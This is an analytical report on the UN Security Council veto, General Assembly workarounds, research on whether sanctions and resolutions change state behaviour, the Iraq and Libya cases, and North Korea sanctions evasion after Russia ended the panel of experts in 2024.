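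When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it told the Council it was acting in self-defence, partly on behalf of two separatist "republics" it had recognised three days earlier. It vetoed a draft resolution, supported by eleven members, that deplored the invasion. In September it vetoed another that condemned the referendums it had organised in occupied regions. The Council could still hold meetings on the war because the veto does not apply to procedural decisions. In February 2025 the Council adopted an American resolution that called for a swift end to the war without blaming Russia. Russia vetoed two European amendments to that text, one reaffirming Ukraine's territorial integrity and one calling for a just peace in line with the Charter.

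Russia faced far more serious consequences over Ukraine than NATO had over Kosovo, but they came from governments acting without the Council. Western governments armed Ukraine, restricted trade with Russia and froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Finland and Sweden joined NATO. But the Council could not order sanctions, so no state had a duty under the Charter to impose them, and China and India bought more Russian oil.

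The United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026 without the Council's authorisation, which left self-defence as their only possible justification under the Charter. The United States had already made that argument for its strikes of June 2025, telling the Council that it was acting in collective self-defence with Israel against Iran's nuclear programme. Most international lawyers accept self-defence only against an attack that has begun or is imminent. A Chinese diplomat objected that both rounds of strikes came "in the midst of negotiations", according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

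The Council condemned only Iran's counterstrikes, and Russia's rival draft calling for an end to the fighting failed. The harm came from the war itself and from Iran's retaliation, which included an effective blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. By mid-September the war had lasted more than six months and reached a stalemate, as Lederer reports in *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026).

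Only Russia had to use its veto to protect itself in these four wars. Over Kosovo and Iran, the drafts calling for an end to the fighting would have failed even without the veto, because they fell far short of the nine votes needed. The United States and its allies usually have more support among the elected members than Russia does. But governments might have worked harder to win votes for those drafts if they had not expected a veto, so these vote counts may understate how much protection the veto gives.

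### Drafts that never reach a vote

A permanent member can often get its way by threatening a veto. Other members then rewrite the draft or drop it, and no veto appears in the statistics. Diplomats call this a hidden or pocket veto. Security Council Report names Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan among the places where such threats prevented meaningful action against atrocities.

Researchers struggle to count hidden vetoes because sponsors usually have a draft issued as an official document only when they expect it to pass. Some veto threats are only hints, and the state concerned may deny having made one. Even a public threat may not be the real reason a draft failed. The sponsors of the second Iraq resolution blamed France, but they had probably not secured the nine votes they needed.

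The recent rise in vetoes may therefore partly reflect a change in tactics. Sievers and Daws note that some Council members have become less willing to hide their divisions from the public. A government may force a vote it expects to lose to make its rival cast an unpopular veto. Russia complains of this and says vetoes often result from a "tactical struggle" rather than disagreements of principle. Bahrain instead tried to avoid a veto of the Hormuz draft by dropping the authorisation to use force, but Russia and China vetoed it anyway, according to Agence France-Presse's *Russia, China veto UN resolution on reopening Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

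### How a veto ended a mission of 35 years

A veto can also end a mission that the Council set up long ago. Morocco annexed Western Sahara, a former Spanish colony, in 1975, which led to a war with the Polisario Front, a movement seeking independence for the territory. In 1991 the UN brokered a ceasefire and sent a mission to monitor it and prepare a referendum on the territory's future. The two sides never agreed on who could vote, so the referendum did not take place. The ceasefire broke down in 2020, but the mission kept monitoring the front line and stayed in contact with both sides.

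The Council had to renew the mandate of its peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara regularly. In October 2025 it renewed the mandate for a year and made Morocco's autonomy plan the basis for negotiations, with Russia abstaining. A year later the United States proposed to go further and affirm that autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty was "the only feasible solution". Lederer (2026), in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, reports that the American draft would have ended the peacekeeping mission on 30 April 2027 and replaced it with a political mission that no longer prepared for a referendum. Gaston (2026), in *Beyond the Veto*, however, describes the draft as extending the existing mission for a year under a different name.

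On 30 October 2026, Russia vetoed the American draft because it sidelined the Sahrawi people's right to self-determination. Russia's own draft, which would have extended the existing mandate for a year, then received three votes in favour, one against and eleven abstentions. The mandate expired the next day, and the mission began to close down. Either draft would have kept UN staff in the territory for at least six more months, but neither power would accept the other's terms.

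Earlier vetoes had ended missions in the same way. In February 1999, China vetoed the renewal of a preventive force in Macedonia shortly after Macedonia recognised Taiwan. In June 2009, Russia ended the UN observer mission in Georgia, the year after the two countries fought a war. In September 2026, Russia joined China in blocking the renewal of the panel of experts on Iran.

The effect of a veto depends on what happens if the Council decides nothing. One permanent member can end a mandate that has an end date by vetoing its renewal, or keep in place a measure that has none, such as the Council's rules on terrorist financing, by vetoing its repeal.

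### Turning to the General Assembly

No state has a veto in the General Assembly. In November 1950, when the Council was deadlocked over the Korean War, the Assembly adopted the "Uniting for Peace" resolution. Under it, the Assembly may recommend collective measures, including armed force in response to aggression, if disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting on a threat to peace. Any nine Council members can refer a crisis to the Assembly, and no permanent member can veto the referral because the vote is procedural. A majority of the Assembly's members can also call an emergency session. Recommendations made in such a session need the support of two-thirds of the members present and voting, and are not binding.

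The Council has referred eight crises to the Assembly in this way. The first two after the Korean War came in the same week of 1956. Britain and France vetoed two draft resolutions on the Suez crisis on 30 October and then attacked Egypt. The Assembly called for a ceasefire and created the first UN peacekeeping force. The two countries stopped fighting within a week and withdrew in December. On 4 November, the Soviet Union vetoed a draft resolution on its invasion of Hungary. The Assembly told it to withdraw too, but Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising and stayed.

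The United States probably did more than the Assembly to end the Suez attack, because it refused to support the falling British pound until Britain withdrew. The Assembly still gave Britain and France a way to leave, since UN peacekeepers could take over their positions. Nobody had the kind of influence over the Soviet Union that the United States had over Britain.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine led the Security Council to refer a crisis to the General Assembly under the Uniting for Peace procedure for the first time in 40 years. On 2 March 2022, the Assembly deplored the invasion by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions. That November it recommended creating a register of the damage Russia had caused, which the Council of Europe set up six months later. The register records claims that Russia may one day have to pay, but the Assembly could not order Russia to pay them or to stop fighting.

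The Assembly can also act without the emergency procedure, because it now meets throughout the year. After repeated vetoes on Syria, it created a body in 2016 to collect evidence of war crimes and another in 2023 to search for missing people. Gaston wants the Assembly to preserve some of the Western Sahara mission's work too. The Assembly has the authority, but a mission needs the consent of whoever controls the territory. Morocco controls most of Western Sahara, and its royal palace has said the conflict no longer belongs on the Security Council's agenda.

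In April 2022, the General Assembly adopted the newest remedy for the veto, a rule proposed by a group led by Liechtenstein. It requires the Assembly to meet within ten working days of every veto, unless an emergency session is already dealing with the matter. The permanent member that cast the veto may speak first but does not have to explain its vote, although every member that cast a veto did so at the meetings held up to the end of 2025. France, Britain and the United States co-sponsored the rule. Security Council Report suggests that they gave up little by doing so, because France and Britain had not cast a veto for decades and the Assembly already debated most American vetoes on Israel.

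There is no sign that the debates deter vetoes. In 2024, vetoes blocked seven drafts, the most since 1986. In July 2022, after a Russian veto, the Council restored an aid route into Syria by accepting the shorter extension that Russia wanted. Denmark credited the Council's ten elected members with helping to restore the route. The Council reached the compromise nine days before the Assembly debated the veto.

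### The duty to abstain

Under Article 27(3) of the Charter, a Council member that is a party to a dispute must abstain from decisions under Chapter VI, which deals with peaceful settlement. Members followed this rule eight times between 1946 and 1951. One scholar counted 16 violations between 1952 and 1990. In a rare case of compliance in 1960, Argentina cited the rule and did not vote on Israel's abduction of the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from Buenos Aires.

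In March 2014, Russia vetoed a draft resolution about its planned referendum in Crimea. No Council member said at the time that it should have abstained. The other permanent members may have kept quiet to protect their own votes in future disputes. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Norway said that Russia should have abstained "in the spirit of the Charter", and many states have since called for the abstention rule to be revived.

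The abstention rule is hard to apply because the Charter does not define a "party to a dispute" or say who decides whether a member is one. Many draft resolutions also cite neither Chapter VI, where the rule applies, nor Chapter VII, where it does not. On 27 March 2026, Liechtenstein and 13 other states circulated a draft General Assembly resolution that would define "party to a dispute", according to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight*. A definition would make violations easier to identify, but the duty to abstain would still not extend to Chapter VII, so Russia could follow the rule and still veto sanctions or force against itself.

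### Pledges and Charter amendment

Some governments have tried to limit the veto through voluntary promises. France and Mexico have asked the permanent members to give it up in cases of mass atrocity. The idea has the support of 107 states, but France is the only permanent member that backs it. A separate code of conduct commits the 130 states that have joined it not to vote against credible drafts to prevent or end atrocities. France and the United Kingdom are the only permanent members among them. As with many shallow treaties, the states that accepted the restraint were already practising it.

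The legal scholar Jennifer Trahan argues that vetoing action against genocide or similar crimes violates existing international law, and suggests that the General Assembly could ask the ICJ for an opinion. Other lawyers doubt that international law limits the veto in this way. Even a non-binding opinion in Trahan's favour would make such vetoes harder to defend.

The only certain way to abolish the veto is to amend the Charter. Under Article 108, an amendment needs approval by two-thirds of the General Assembly and ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members. Each of the five can therefore protect its veto by not ratifying.

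Permanent members sometimes accept amendments they dislike. In 1963, the Assembly voted to enlarge the Council from 11 members to 15. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained, yet all four had ratified the change by 1965. They did not want to offend the many newly independent states that supported it. But the amendment left their vetoes intact, so it is weak evidence that they would agree to give them up.

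### The case for the veto

Defenders of the veto argue that the UN would lose its strongest members without it. Japan left the League of Nations in 1933, after the League's Assembly condemned its seizure of Manchuria. Under the League's rules, Japan's own vote did not count, much as Article 27(3) would require a party to a dispute to abstain. Russia stayed in the UN after a similar condemnation in 2022, and it had a good reason to, because it would have lost its veto by leaving.

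In 1950, the Soviet Union missed its chance to veto Council action on Korea because it was boycotting the Council. It had stayed away since January to protest that the Nationalist government in Taiwan still represented China. In June, the Council recommended that states help South Korea repel the North's invasion. The Soviet delegate returned in August and could block further decisions.

The Korean War also supports the argument that the veto prevents wars between major powers. China's Communist government had no seat on the Council, so it could not veto the operation, and its troops were soon fighting an American-led coalition under the UN flag. In February 1951, the General Assembly called on states to assist the coalition. This is the only time it has recommended the use of force under "Uniting for Peace", and lawyers still disagree about whether it added anything to what the Council had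 already approved.

Other things besides the veto prevent such wars today. Western governments have avoided fighting Russia over Ukraine mainly because Russia has nuclear weapons. A Council majority also could not compel anyone to fight, since no state ever agreed to place forces at the Council's disposal. Still, if the Council ordered force against a nuclear power, it would either start a very dangerous war or show that nobody would carry out its orders.

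This reasoning supports a veto over sanctions and force directed at a major power, but it is a much weaker justification for vetoes that keep out new UN members, protect an ally or close a monitoring mission. The small states at San Francisco made a similar distinction when they objected to a veto over peaceful settlement. The permanent members could narrow the veto this way without risking a war among themselves, but they would lose a tool that most of them still use for other purposes.

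## When have Security Council resolutions changed what a government did?

Because permanent members can veto measures against themselves, the Security Council directs nearly all its demands at weaker states and rebel groups, and even they often ignore those demands. Researchers have tried to measure how often these targets comply and whether the Council's actions make a difference, mostly using data on sanctions and civil wars.

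### How often UN sanctions work

The Council's early sanctions sometimes cut off most of a country's trade. Since 1994 the Council has imposed only targeted sanctions, which restrict particular leaders, companies or goods, such as weapons or diamonds. More than forty scholars and officials formed the Targeted Sanctions Consortium to find out whether these work. *UN targeted sanctions datasets (1991–2013)* (Biersteker, Eckert and colleagues, 2018) describes the consortium's final data, which cover 23 sanctions regimes.

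The researchers divided these regimes into 63 episodes. Under the Targeted Sanctions Consortium's codebook (2019), a new episode usually begins when a resolution changes the type, target or purpose of the sanctions. The sanctions on Libya over the Lockerbie bombing, for example, make up three episodes, because the Council tightened them in 1993 and suspended them in 1999.

*Designing United Nations Targeted Sanctions* (2012), which published the Targeted Sanctions Consortium's first results, examines what the Council was trying to do in each sanctions episode. The Council might aim to coerce the target into changing its behaviour, to constrain it by making weapons or money harder to get, or to signal that the target had violated an international norm. Most people judge sanctions only by whether they coerce, which is the aim they achieve least often. Biersteker and van Bergeijk's *How and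 When Do Sanctions Work?* later reported lower figures.

| Purpose | Effective, first results (56 episodes) | Effective, later results |
|---|---|---|
| Coerce | 13% | 10% |
| Constrain | 42% | 27% |
| Signal | 43% | 27% |

Seven extra episodes can hardly explain such large drops, so the researchers probably also rescored some of the earlier ones. This shows how much the results depend on judgement. They also rest on few successes, since 10 per cent of 63 episodes is about six.

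The hardest judgement was how much the sanctions had contributed to an outcome, because the Council did not rely on sanctions alone in any of the 56 episodes in the first study. Negotiators, peacekeepers, courts or armies were also involved, and any of them might have brought about the outcome.

The figures may also understate what sanctions can do, because when a threat alone works, there are no sanctions to study. Biersteker and van Bergeijk mention reports that the threat of sanctions helped persuade Yemen's president to step down in 2012 and South Sudan's president to sign a peace agreement in 2015. The Consortium also left out embargoes on whole economies, including the one on Iraq in the 1990s.

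Arms embargoes were the most common sanctions but among the least effective when the Council used them alone, while bans on the diamond trade seemed to work well. In a larger database of almost 200 uses of sanctions by states and international organisations, about one in three succeeded. The rate rises to almost half when the target's trade with the countries imposing the sanctions is worth more than 10 per cent of its economy.

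About 40 per cent of the successes in changing behaviour came in the first year. Biersteker and van Bergeijk attribute this to targets finding new suppliers and markets over time. But governments that care little about the disputed policy will also give in soonest, so those still holding out in later years are the more stubborn ones.

### Counting compliance in civil wars

*A New Study on the UN Security Council and Civil Wars* (2010), from the International Peace Institute, a research organisation in New York, examines how warring parties respond to the Council. It counts 44 civil wars between 1989 and 2006. The Council adopted 617 resolutions on 27 of them and none on the other 17. It made 88 per cent of its demands to parties in Africa and Europe, although Asia and the Americas had more than 40 per cent of the wars. The Institute's researchers think the veto helped keep the Council out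 of conflicts on the permanent members' territory or in areas they consider vital.

About 44 per cent of the demands only repeated promises the parties had made in earlier agreements. As with shallow treaties, compliance with such a demand may be weak evidence of the Council's power. But warring parties often break these promises, so a reminder backed by sanctions could still affect what they do.

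To measure compliance, the Institute built a database of 1,531 demands from 367 resolutions adopted between 1989 and 2003. Mikulaschek (2009), in *Understanding Compliance With UN Security Council Resolutions in Civil Wars*, told the experts who judged the demands to use four scores:

1. no compliance, or almost none
2. compliance in a minority of incidents, or only with the less important parts of the demand
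3. compliance in a majority of incidents, or with the more important parts
4. full compliance, or almost full.

A later manual by Mikulaschek and Perry (2012), *Understanding Compliance with Security Council Demands*, calls for two experts to rate the depth of each demand and score compliance with it in the short and medium term. The experts must ignore whether the Council "invites" or "demands" something. The database records that wording separately, so researchers can test whether stronger wording goes with better compliance.

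An average of these scores would be hard to interpret. If the Council repeats a demand in ten resolutions because a militia keeps ignoring it, the database counts ten failures. Parties addressed in the same demand share one score, so a government that obeys can get a low score because the rebels it is fighting do not. The scores also measure only whether behaviour matched the demand, not why.

Caro-Burnett and Weese (2023), in *UN Security Council Elections as an Incentive for Compliance*, used the database to study why governments comply. They found that governments complied more in the years before they won an elected seat on the Council than afterwards. They also found that countries facing heavier demands were more likely to win a seat, and conclude that UN members use seats to reward costly cooperation. The drop after the election is good evidence for this, because a country that was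 cooperative by nature would have had no reason to change. Permanent members already have their seats, so this reward gives them no reason to comply.

### Peace agreements and separatist disputes

Hauenstein and Joshi examined 34 comprehensive peace agreements signed since 1989 in *Remaining Seized of the Matter*. They report in Good Authority (2020) that the parties carried out 57 per cent of an agreement on average when the UN provided neither resolutions nor peacekeepers, and 78 per cent when the Security Council passed resolutions.

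With both resolutions and peacekeepers, the implementation rate was only 68 per cent. Peacekeepers probably did not cause the lower rate, since the Council tends to send them to the most difficult conflicts, where any agreement would be harder to carry out. Resolutions cannot be credited with the whole 21-point difference between 57 and 78 per cent either, because the Council may pay most attention to peace processes that powerful governments already support.

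Hauenstein and Joshi do suggest how resolutions could help, since those that shamed violators, brought in local groups or raised resources were associated with better compliance. In 1993, for example, the Council asked donors for prompt assistance to Mozambique's peace process, and a conference three months later raised another $70 million. Benson and Tucker (2022), in *The Importance of UN Security Council Resolutions in Peacekeeping Operations*, similarly found that rebels attacked civilians less where the UN had more troops and the Council condemned the rebels more strongly.

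Prevention is harder to measure, because researchers have to identify wars that might have happened. In *Resolving Civil Wars before They Start*, Beardsley, Cunningham and White (2015) studied 142 disputes between 1960 and 2005 in which an ethnic group wanted more autonomy or independence. They gave each relevant resolution a weight of 1 in the year the Council adopted it, falling to 0.5 after four years and 0.25 after eight, and tested whether these weights predicted the outbreak of fighting.

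Fighting was about 60 per cent less likely to start soon after the Council had ordered mediation, fact-finding or other diplomatic work on a dispute. Condemnations had no clear effect. Fighting was more likely after sanctions aimed at the dispute itself, but four of the five cases behind this result came from the Balkans. Disputes almost never turned into armed conflict when the Council had authorised force in a wider conflict nearby.

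Beardsley and colleagues tested whether the Council had simply picked the easy disputes for diplomacy and found no sign that it had. Their result still depends on few cases, because the Council ordered diplomacy toward only 11 of the 142 movements. It also concerns offers of help more than orders, so it shows little about whether the Council can make an unwilling government obey.

### Iraq's expulsion from Kuwait

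Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. The same day, the Council demanded that Iraq withdraw, and four days later it banned nearly all trade with the country. The embargo stopped Iraq's oil exports, its main source of income, but after almost four months Iraqi troops were still in Kuwait. On 29 November the Council adopted resolution 678, which authorised force if Iraq did not leave by 15 January.

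Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, let the deadline pass. The coalition began bombing on 17 January 1991 and drove his army out by the end of February. The resolution did not persuade him, and the United States might have fought without it. But it helped President George H. W. Bush win the consent of Congress. The Senate approved the war by only 52 votes to 47, in a measure that cited resolution 678. The resolution also made it easier for Arab governments to send troops and for allies to pay most of the cost.

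### Iraq's disarmament

In April 1991 the Council set the terms of the Gulf War ceasefire in resolution 687. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with ranges over 150 kilometres and its nuclear weapons programme. The Council created a team of inspectors, UNSCOM, for the missiles and the chemical and biological weapons, and gave the nuclear work to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Council would lift the ban on Iraqi oil exports once Iraq had disarmed.

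Iraq accepted the terms but tried to evade them. It hid its nuclear programme until inspectors found the evidence, and it denied having made biological weapons until 1995. By then, UNSCOM had discovered that Iraq had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use. That August, Saddam's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan, and Iraq then handed over a large collection of documents. Inspectors supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, about 690 tonnes of chemical agents and the main biological weapons plant.

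Iraq had also secretly destroyed many weapons in the summer of 1991 and kept poor records, so it could not later prove that they were gone. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return until November 2002. They had found no banned stockpiles by the time the United States and Britain invaded four months later.

After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile and stopped trying to build nuclear weapons in 1991, and had given up its biological programme in the mid-1990s. Troops did find thousands of chemical shells, but these dated from before 1991. The Council had largely achieved the disarmament it ordered, but the governments that had pressed hardest for it did not believe it had.

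This was possible because Iraq had just lost a war, inspectors could go almost anywhere, and the embargo gave Saddam a reason to cooperate while depriving him of money to rebuild. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that he wanted above all to end the sanctions, though it thought he hoped to resume some weapons work afterwards. He also wanted Iran to suspect that he still had such weapons, which helps explain why he acted as if he were hiding something.

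The United States weakened Iraq's incentive to disarm. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the idea that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons, and suggested that they would last as long as Saddam ruled. The embargo also impoverished ordinary Iraqis. Biersteker and van Bergeijk note that Saddam's government could shift the losses onto its opponents and reward its supporters, which strengthened its hold on power.

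### Libya and the Lockerbie suspects

The Lockerbie bombing of December 1988 killed 270 people. In March 1992, to make Libya hand over the two suspects, the Council banned arms sales to the country and flights to and from it. In November 1993 it added a freeze on some Libyan assets and a ban on certain oil equipment. It never banned Libyan oil exports, which several European countries bought in large quantities.

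Libya waited, saying that the suspects could not get a fair trial in Scotland or the United States, and offered to send them to a neutral country. It also lobbied other African and Arab governments. In June 1998 the Organisation of African Unity decided that its members would stop observing the flight ban in September unless Britain and the United States accepted a trial in a neutral country.

In August 1998 the two governments proposed a trial in the Netherlands before Scottish judges. The Council endorsed the plan and promised to suspend the sanctions as soon as the suspects arrived. Nelson Mandela and a Saudi envoy helped persuade the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, to accept the plan. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan assured him in writing that the trial would not be used to undermine his government. Libya handed over the two men on 5 April 1999, and the Council suspended the sanctions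 that day. In 2001 the judges convicted one and acquitted the other. The Council lifted the sanctions permanently in September 2003, after Libya had accepted responsibility for the bombing and agreed to compensate the victims' families.

Sanctions probably contributed, since Libya wanted them lifted and had offered nothing comparable before the Council threatened them. But they took seven years, and the final terms were close to what Libya had proposed. African governments' refusal to keep enforcing the flight ban also put pressure on Britain and the United States to compromise. Biersteker and van Bergeijk attribute the breakthrough to the promise to suspend sanctions. They also point out that the demand was narrow, since a government can hand over suspects without giving up power. Gaddafi could also be reasonably sure that the Council would keep its promise.

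### Libya in 2011

When Libyans rose against Gaddafi in February 2011, his forces shot protesters and the revolt became a civil war. The Council unanimously imposed an arms embargo, froze the assets of Gaddafi's family and referred the situation to the International Criminal Court. Gaddafi kept fighting, and by mid-March his army was approaching Benghazi, the rebels' main city, and the Arab League had asked for a no-fly zone.

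On 17 March, in resolution 1973, the Council demanded a ceasefire and authorised states to use "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, but ruled out a foreign occupation force. Gaddafi's government announced a ceasefire the next day but continued its attacks. On 19 March French, British and American forces began air strikes, which stopped the army outside Benghazi.

NATO then kept bombing for seven months, while France and Qatar supplied weapons to the rebels. In April the American, British and French leaders wrote that they could not imagine a future for Libya with Gaddafi in power. Rebels captured and killed him in October. Supporters of the campaign argued that civilians would never be safe while he ruled. Russia, China, South Africa and others replied that the Council had authorised protecting civilians, not overthrowing a government. In 2016 a British parliamentary committee concluded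 that a limited intervention had drifted into a policy of regime change.

The dispute soon affected how the Council handled Syria. On 4 October 2011 Russia and China vetoed a draft that condemned the Syrian government's violence, and the Russian ambassador said the Council could not consider Syria separately from what had happened in Libya. Both countries also had older motives. Syria was a Russian ally that bought Russian weapons, and Russia and China had vetoed drafts on Myanmar in 2007 and Zimbabwe in 2008, before the Libyan war. South Africa's vote is better evidence that the grievance over Libya was genuine. South Africa had voted for resolution 1973 but abstained on the Syria draft, saying it feared another attempt at regime change.

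Libya also gave other rulers a reason to distrust such bargains. Gaddafi had surrendered the Lockerbie suspects and, in 2003, his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. In 2011, governments that had welcomed those steps helped overthrow him. North Korea's government has often cited his fate as a reason to keep its nuclear weapons.

### Conditions for success

All four resolutions had the permanent members' consent, but not always their support:

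| Resolution | Main purpose | For | Against | Abstained | Permanent members abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 678 (1990) | Authorise force to free Kuwait | 12 | 2 | 1 | China |
| 687 (1991) | Disarm Iraq | 12 | 1 | 2 | None |
| 748 (1992) | Impose sanctions on Libya | 10 | 0 | 5 | China |
| 1973 (2011) | Authorise force in Libya | 10 | 0 | 5 | China and Russia |

A resolution could still have an effect when a power abstained, as long as that power did not later help the target resist. The Soviet Union had been Iraq's main arms supplier, but by 1990 it wanted good relations with the West and voted for resolution 678. If it had kept supplying Iraq, the embargo would have been much harder to enforce and the war much harder to fight.

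Abstentions have become more common. In June 2026 China and Pakistan organised an informal meeting of Council members on what they called the "implementation gap", according to a United Nations transcript. Thompson (2026), in *Statement by Shamala Kandiah Thompson*, told the meeting that the Council used to adopt most sanctions and peacekeeping mandates unanimously, but now often adopts them despite serious disagreement. She thought unity could help put pressure on the parties but left open how much it affects compliance. Security Council Report (2026) found that warring parties increasingly contest or ignore the Council's decisions.

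Specific demands are easier for governments to obey, and compliance with them is easier to check. Anyone could see that Libya had delivered two men to the Netherlands, whereas verifying Iraq's disarmament required years of inspections. But good evidence does not produce compliance by itself. Thompson observed that the Council's sanctions committees and investigators already report many violations, and that the usual problems are inconsistent enforcement, limited capacity and disagreement about what the sanctions are for.

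Someone also has to supply the force or bear the cost of lost trade. In all these cases, the United States and its allies were willing to do so, and the target could do little in return. Unlike China, Russia and the United States, Iraq and Libya had no nuclear weapons or veto, and their economies were small enough for richer countries to do without.

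## What becomes of UN sanctions when permanent members stop enforcing them?

China and Russia voted for all the sanctions that the Security Council imposed on North Korea and Iran between 2006 and 2017, and later turned against them. They cannot repeal the sanctions without Western consent, but they can stop applying them and shut down the monitoring. The United States also voted for the resolution that lifted the sanctions on Iran and later undercut it.

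A sanctions committee and a panel of experts usually oversee each set of UN sanctions. All fifteen Council members sit on the committee, which keeps the list of people and companies under sanctions and grants exemptions. It decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The panel, made up of independent investigators, reports violations to the Council. The sanctions on North Korea and Iran have no end date, but the Council has to renew each panel's mandate every year.

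### North Korea under ten resolutions

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1993, after inspectors found signs that it had made more plutonium than it had declared, it gave the required three months' notice of withdrawal, then suspended the notice one day before the withdrawal took effect. In January 2003, after the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium, North Korea revived the old notice and said only one day of it was left. The other parties have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was lawful.

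That dispute mattered less after North Korea's first nuclear test, on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Council decided under Chapter VII, in resolution 1718, that North Korea must give up its nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. A state can withdraw from a treaty, but it has no such way out of a Council decision. The Council adopted nine more sanctions resolutions by the end of 2017, all of them unanimously. These were the most important of the ten:

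| Resolution | Prompted by | Main new measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1718 (2006) | First nuclear test | Bans on trade in heavy weapons and on supplying nuclear, missile and luxury goods |
| 1874 (2009) | Second nuclear test | Ban on nearly all arms trade, panel of experts |
| 2270 (2016) | Fourth nuclear test | Inspection of all cargo, limits on coal and iron exports |
| 2371 (2017) | Long-range missile tests | Ban on coal, iron and seafood exports |
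| 2375 (2017) | Sixth nuclear test | Ban on textile exports and new work permits |
| 2397 (2017) | Long-range missile test | Cap on refined oil of 500,000 barrels a year, all workers abroad to return by the end of 2019 |

China accounts for more than 90 per cent of North Korea's foreign trade, so the later sanctions depended mostly on Chinese customs officers, who seem to have enforced them at first. By China's own figures, its imports from North Korea fell by 88 per cent in 2018. Those figures leave out smuggling, but such a large fall is hard to explain unless China was enforcing the new bans.

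In resolution 2397 the Council had also decided to restrict oil further if North Korea tested another intercontinental missile. North Korea did so in March 2022. That May the United States proposed cutting the cap on refined oil to 375,000 barrels, and thirteen members voted in favour. China and Russia vetoed the draft, blocking a step they had agreed to in advance. They argued that more sanctions would not bring North Korea back to negotiations.

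### Chinese tolerance and Russian trade

China contributes to the evasion mainly by failing to stop it. In 2020 the panel of experts published one government's estimate that North Korea had exported 3.7 million tonnes of coal between January and August 2019, mostly by transferring it at sea to Chinese barges. China says it carries out the sanctions. As with the CFC-11 made by Chinese foam companies, outsiders cannot easily tell how much officials knew, but the barges had to unload the banned coal somewhere, and officials could have noticed it there.

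The Russian state itself violates the sanctions on North Korea. Much of the evidence comes from *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), a report by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, the eleven governments that took over the panel's work. In September 2023, North Korea began sending ammunition for Russia's war in Ukraine. One of the eleven governments estimates that Russian ships carried up to 9 million shells and rockets in 2024. The Open Source Centre, a British research group, put the number at 4.2 to 5.8 million between August 2023 and March 2025. It counted fewer kinds of ammunition, so the estimates are not strictly comparable, but either would be a massive breach of the arms embargo.

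North Korea also supplied at least 100 ballistic missiles in 2024, according to one of the eleven governments. Investigators from Conflict Armament Research, another British group, examined the remains of several in Ukraine and found Korean lettering on some components. One missile had parts marked "113", which probably stands for the year 2024 in the North Korean calendar.

North Korea sent more than 11,000 soldiers to Russia in late 2024, and both governments acknowledged the deployment in April 2025. Russia's training of these soldiers also violated the sanctions. In return for the troops, Russia is believed to have supplied air defence systems and jamming equipment, and to have passed on data that made North Korean missiles more accurate.

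Russia also exceeded the oil cap. The deliveries governments reported to the sanctions committee for 2024 came to about 60 per cent of the permitted 500,000 barrels. But the Open Source Centre and the BBC used satellite images to count 43 visits by North Korean tankers to a Russian terminal between March and October of that year, and estimated that the tankers had collected more than a million barrels. Russia made little effort to hide some of its other violations. In August 2024 Kim Jong Sik, a weapons official under a UN travel ban, attended a military trade fair in Moscow.

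### The end of the North Korea panel

On 28 March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the North Korea panel, which had operated for fifteen years and produced 20 reports. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. Russia said the panel had become a tool of Western governments. It had wanted the Council to review the sanctions themselves every year.

The eleven governments think Russia wanted to stop an investigation of its own conduct. All of them support Ukraine, so they are not neutral, but the timing favours their explanation. Three weeks before the veto, the panel published a report that covered arms shipments to Russia. In April, shortly before its mandate ran out, three of its experts travelled to Ukraine and found that a missile that had hit Kharkiv in January was North Korean.

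The eleven governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team that October. They are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The team has no mandate from the Council, but its members sent their first report to the Council's president, and UN records show that the UN issued it as an official document in June 2025. A second report, in October 2025, covered computer crime and estimated that North Korea had stolen about $2.8 billion in cryptocurrency since the start of 2024.

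The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's third report, *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), covers the North Korean workers whom UN sanctions required every country to send home by the end of 2019. It estimates that North Korea earned $450 million to $800 million from them in 2025 and took 80 to 90 per cent of their wages. Between 20,000 and 70,000 work in China. Another 15,000 to 30,000 work in Russia, where some build military drones. The Russian government gives workers student visas to disguise them as students. The team warned 35 countries before publication and included replies that added new information.

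The total is between 35,600 and 101,280 workers in at least 17 countries. In its March 2024 report, the UN panel counted more than 100,000 workers in about 40 countries. These figures do not show that the trade in labour has grown since the panel closed, though it probably has in Russia.

### Did smuggling increase after the panel closed?

The Seoul-based Citizens' Alliance for North Korean Human Rights and the British research group Data Desk counted 3,756 large ships in satellite images of five North Korean ports in 2025, up from 783 in 2019 (AsiaOne, *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses, rights group*, 2026). Ships under sanctions made up to 25 visits to foreign ports in 2025, compared with four in 2019. The two groups say the trade has accelerated since Russia's veto closed the panel.

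Their numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. The count includes every ship large enough to carry cargo such as coal, iron or weapons, and the same ship can appear in many images. Comparing 2019 with 2025 also cannot show whether traffic rose before or after the veto, and North Korea closed its borders over COVID-19 in between. South Korea's intelligence service estimates that the North exported about 1.5 million tonnes of coal in 2025. The Citizens' Alliance calls this a bare minimum, but it is less than half of what the panel reported for eight months of 2019, when UN monitoring was fully in place.

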